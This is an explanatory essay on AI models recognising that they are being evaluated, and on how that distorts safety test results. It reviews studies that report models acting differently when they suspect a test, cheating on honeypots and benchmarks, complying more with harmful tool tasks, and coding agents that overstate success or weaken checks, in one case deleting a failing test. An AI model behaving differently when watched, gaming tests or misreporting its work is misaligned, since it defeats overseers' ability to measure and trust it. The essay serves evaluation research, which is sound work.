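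### Why sorting runs by what the model said can mislead

The obvious way to measure the effect of recognition is to compare runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) made this comparison in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, using three open models and a large set of harmful requests. QwQ-32B carried out the request in 16% of the runs where it mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it didn't. The other two models showed the same pattern. On these figures, suspecting a test seems to make models less likely to carry out harmful requests.

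But the requests that aroused suspicion were not a random sample. A blatantly harmful request is more likely than a mild one to make a model both refuse and suspect a test, and Abdelnabi and Salem think this explains the pattern. To find out what recognition causes, a researcher has to change whether the model suspects a test while keeping the request the same.

They did so by editing the models. They first trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether a passage of its reasoning was about being tested. They then found the weights most closely aligned with that signal and adjusted them to strengthen or suppress it. The edits changed what the models wrote as intended. On HarmBench, QwQ mentioned a test in 23% of its replies before editing, in 55% after they strengthened the signal, and in none after they suppressed it.

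The next test used 150 harmful tasks, such as producing a false academic transcript, that required a tool. The table shows how often each model used the tool when the task named a real target, such as a university.

| Model | Unedited | Recognition suppressed | Recognition strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 9% | 28% |

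Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when the edit suppressed its suspicion, so an ordinary test would have made it look safer than it was. The other two models carried out more harmful tasks when the edit strengthened their suspicion, the opposite of what sorting the runs had suggested. They may have treated the task as an exercise in which nobody could get hurt. This would fit with the finding that all three unedited models complied more often when the target was plainly fictional. QwQ, for example, complied 70% of the time with an invented university and 36% of the time with a real one.

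The experiment has weaknesses. Changing a model's weights can have side effects, and Qwen3's rate rose at least slightly whether the researchers strengthened or suppressed recognition. The edits that suppressed recognition could be up to five times as strong as those that strengthened it. Distill-Qwen's fall of 3 points may be due to chance, since there were only 150 tasks. On HarmBench and the original written requests, the edits made no significant difference to how often models complied, although the automated judge may have missed partial compliance. The large changes on the tool tasks are still good evidence that recognition can alter behaviour, and that the direction of the effect varies between models.

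### When recognition changes nothing

In many tests, recognition has little visible effect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. But it found "only modest behavioral effects", so in the formula the second bracket was large and the first was small.

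*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behave in safety tests and in *production*, meaning ordinary use by customers or staff. The models worked as agents on long tasks in which they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six had a lower success rate in the tests than on similar decisions in production.

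If an agent is less cautious in tests than in production, an accurate hypothetical answer can look wrong. Suppose an agent says it would respect 95% of warnings, and it respects 80% in tests and 94% in production. A researcher with only the test results would conclude that the agent overstates its caution by 15 percentage points.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models knew about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The models with the largest gaps between tests and production also most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that thinks it is being timed might treat a warning as an obstacle.

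*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models' written reasoning. Different beliefs about a test are associated with different behaviour, and the belief that helps predict compliance is that the test measures capabilities. Counting all mentions of a test together hides these differences, because two models could mention tests equally often while one becomes more careful and the other less careful.

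Hsu and Arnesen's experiment shows that a stated purpose can change test results, but it doesn't show that mistaken guesses cause the whole gap. Tests usually contain harder or stranger decisions than everyday work, and the two are hard to match.

If telling a model that it is being tested doesn't change its behaviour, the result should also be read with caution, because the model may already have known. The model in the earlier example misbehaves in 2% of apparent tests and 20% of apparently real cases. If it recognises 90% of tests without help, telling it about all of them lowers the measured rate only from 3.8% to 2%, a change that an experiment with a few hundred runs would probably miss. Convincing the same model that every run was real would raise the rate to 20%, which is much easier to detect. Experiments that reduce suspicion are therefore more informative about such a model than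 experiments that increase it.

The effect of a reminder can also change from one version of a model to the next. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a *honeypot*, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

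The experiment took a few days and used one honeypot, and its author calls the result very tentative. The added line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so a bare mention of a benchmark might not have had the same effect. But the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating is large. The 34% rate without the line may also differ from the rate in real use, since the model could have recognised some of those runs as tests anyway. It did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws.

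### The latest system cards

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. Developers now report how common this awareness is, but are less clear about how much it matters.

Anthropic had an automated investigator examine Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity in each transcript of a behavioural audit. A second model then scored, from 1 to 10, how far Mythos had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high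 reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The two figures come from different methods, so they don't show which model is more aware.

cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A score of 6 means that awareness influenced a choice, but the choice might be adding a remark about the test or might be refraining from fraud. A reader who learns that 43% of the transcripts were affected therefore can't tell whether the model's measured misbehaviour is too low, too high or about right.

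Models probably recognise some kinds of test more often than others. Scenes that tempt a model to do something terrible tend to be dramatic and unusual, which makes them easier to recognise. If the 43% of scenes recognised as tests included every scene in which the model would otherwise have misbehaved, the audit could find nothing wrong. If recognition were instead spread evenly over situations, the invented model would still have a measured rate of misbehaviour of about 12%, high enough to alarm its developer.

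Anthropic had this problem in 2025 with scenes designed to lead a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results because the model had often explicitly identified the scenes as tests. Since all the scenes were variants of three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had recognised many others without mentioning it. The decision was sensible, and the same doubt applies to the spotless records of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in Blandfort and Pawar's company-email scenes. If the models recognised those scenes, their records are weak evidence of how they would act in a real emergency.

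### People who know they are in a study

People also change their behaviour when they know that someone is observing them, which psychologists call the *Hawthorne effect*. *Research participation effects* points out that taking part in a study that questions people repeatedly can similarly alter their behaviour, thoughts or feelings. Earlier questions can then bias later measurements. For example, someone who has to report their drinking every month may start to drink less.

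Researchers can measure how much being surveyed changes people's later behaviour by choosing at random whom to survey, then using sales or medical records to compare the people they surveyed with those they didn't. For a language model, asking the question in a separate conversation usually avoids this effect.

Test recognition is a bigger problem in studies of models than in studies of people. The students who received the misdirected scholarship email and the employers who received fictitious applications had little reason to suspect a study, and the Swiss voters weren't in one. A model's training data may include descriptions of well-known tests, and any small oddity in the text of a staged scene may be a clue that it is a test.

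People who know they are in a study can still face real consequences. The subjects who bid to avoid eating pigs' feet knew they were in an experiment, but those who bid too little still had to eat them. A model that recognises a simulated office is right to conclude that no email will reach anyone. It then has a reason to behave better, because someone is watching, but also a reason to care less, because nothing is at stake. The lack of stakes may be why recognising a test made some of Abdelnabi and Salem's models more compliant with harmful requests.

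### More convincing scenes

Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by replacing invented company names with plausible ones, adding incidental details of ordinary work and varying the plot from test to test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting tests in the style of real use and adding neutral control versions.

Plausible details make a test harder to recognise, but models sometimes suspect one anyway. In Abdelnabi and Salem's data, 36% to 47% of the passages in which a model suspected a test came from requests with realistic names and addresses. Newer models are getting better at recognising tests, so a scenario that convinces a current model may not convince a later one.

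Li and colleagues want developers to publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. A low score would be reassuring, because a model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave differently because it recognises the test. But the score would show only that the model failed to tell them apart when asked. The model might have answered dishonestly or responded to a cue that the questions didn't cover.

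The results of Hsu and Arnesen suggest that disguising what a test measures may matter more than disguising that it is a test. Hiding the purpose isn't a complete solution either, because a model that can't identify it may guess, and a wrong guess also changes the model's behaviour.

Editing a model to suppress its suspicion can reveal behaviour that an ordinary test misses, as it did with Qwen3. A developer who finds no change after such an edit learns less, because the edit may have removed the model's remarks about tests without removing its suspicion. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, pushing the internal signal towards "test" made models mention tests more, but pushing it the other way didn't reliably reduce those mentions, partly because they were already rare.

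OpenAI also builds tests from real incidents. After pausing internal use of a model that had misbehaved on long tasks, the company turned the failures into new tests, and it reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. This evidence is valuable because it links a test to real use. But OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and other safeguards at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed. Such tests also cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already noticed.

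### Replayed conversations

A researcher can avoid inventing a scene by taking a real conversation, deleting the assistant's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. The user's requests, mistakes and digressions are then genuine, and the new reply is not sent to anyone. The researcher could also ask a separate copy of the model what it would do at the same point, then compare this hypothetical answer with the new reply.

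Replays still contain clues about whether they are real, because a conversation that began with one company's model keeps that model's style. Li and colleagues found that style affects whether a record looks real. Every model they tested judged coding sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Overall, which model wrote a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

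Regenerating the last reply, or even more of the conversation, didn't remove this influence. When the researchers had another model rewrite the last nine messages, the original writer's identity still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family as the one being tested. That isn't possible for a developer's first model, and later models may still write differently from earlier ones in their family.

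Replaying an agent's work is harder, because if the agent runs a different command from the one in the record, the researcher has to simulate the result, and errors in the simulation may reveal that it is a test. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The comparison is useful because both models faced the same kind of work, but some of Astra's improvement could come from being better at recognising the simulation. OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

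A replay also can't show how the model would behave in a situation that has never come up. If no user has given the model access to a hospital's records, there is no such conversation to replay.

### Records of real use

Records of ordinary deployment are the closest equivalent to an investor's brokerage account. Some models will mistake some real cases for tests, but this doesn't distort the result, because what they do in those cases is part of how they behave in use.

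In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and others from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. Zhang used a language model to identify sessions in which the agent overstated success or weakened checks on the work without the user's permission. The table shows how often severe cases were found.

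| Behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening checks | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The acts recorded in these collections were real and had consequences. In one session, an agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one that it couldn't get to work. But the two collections differ too much in their users, tasks and models for either to give a general rate of misbehaviour in use. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because the work wasn't divided among them at random. Someone checking a model's prediction about itself would reach a different conclusion with each collection.

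The figures also depend on the model that scored the sessions. Zhang and colleagues refined its instructions mainly to avoid false accusations of severe misbehaviour, so it may have missed some real cases. It could use only what was in the transcript, so it could not detect an agent's false claim that looked the same as a true one.

The largest gap in these records is rare behaviour. No severe case of weakened checks appeared in 3,671 sessions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, or one in 1,200. A disastrous act that happened once in 100,000 sessions would probably not appear in these records, and if it did, someone would already have suffered the consequences. The records also don't cover what a model does in settings where no records are kept.

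OpenAI has started to track the gap between test results and production. A developer with both kinds of data for many kinds of decision could calibrate test rates against production rates, as Bernheim and colleagues did with hypothetical and real purchases. But the calibration would be based on common decisions, such as whether to heed a warning while editing code, and a model might respond quite differently when it recognises a test of something rarer and more serious. For those decisions, the developer would have test results but no production data to compare them with.
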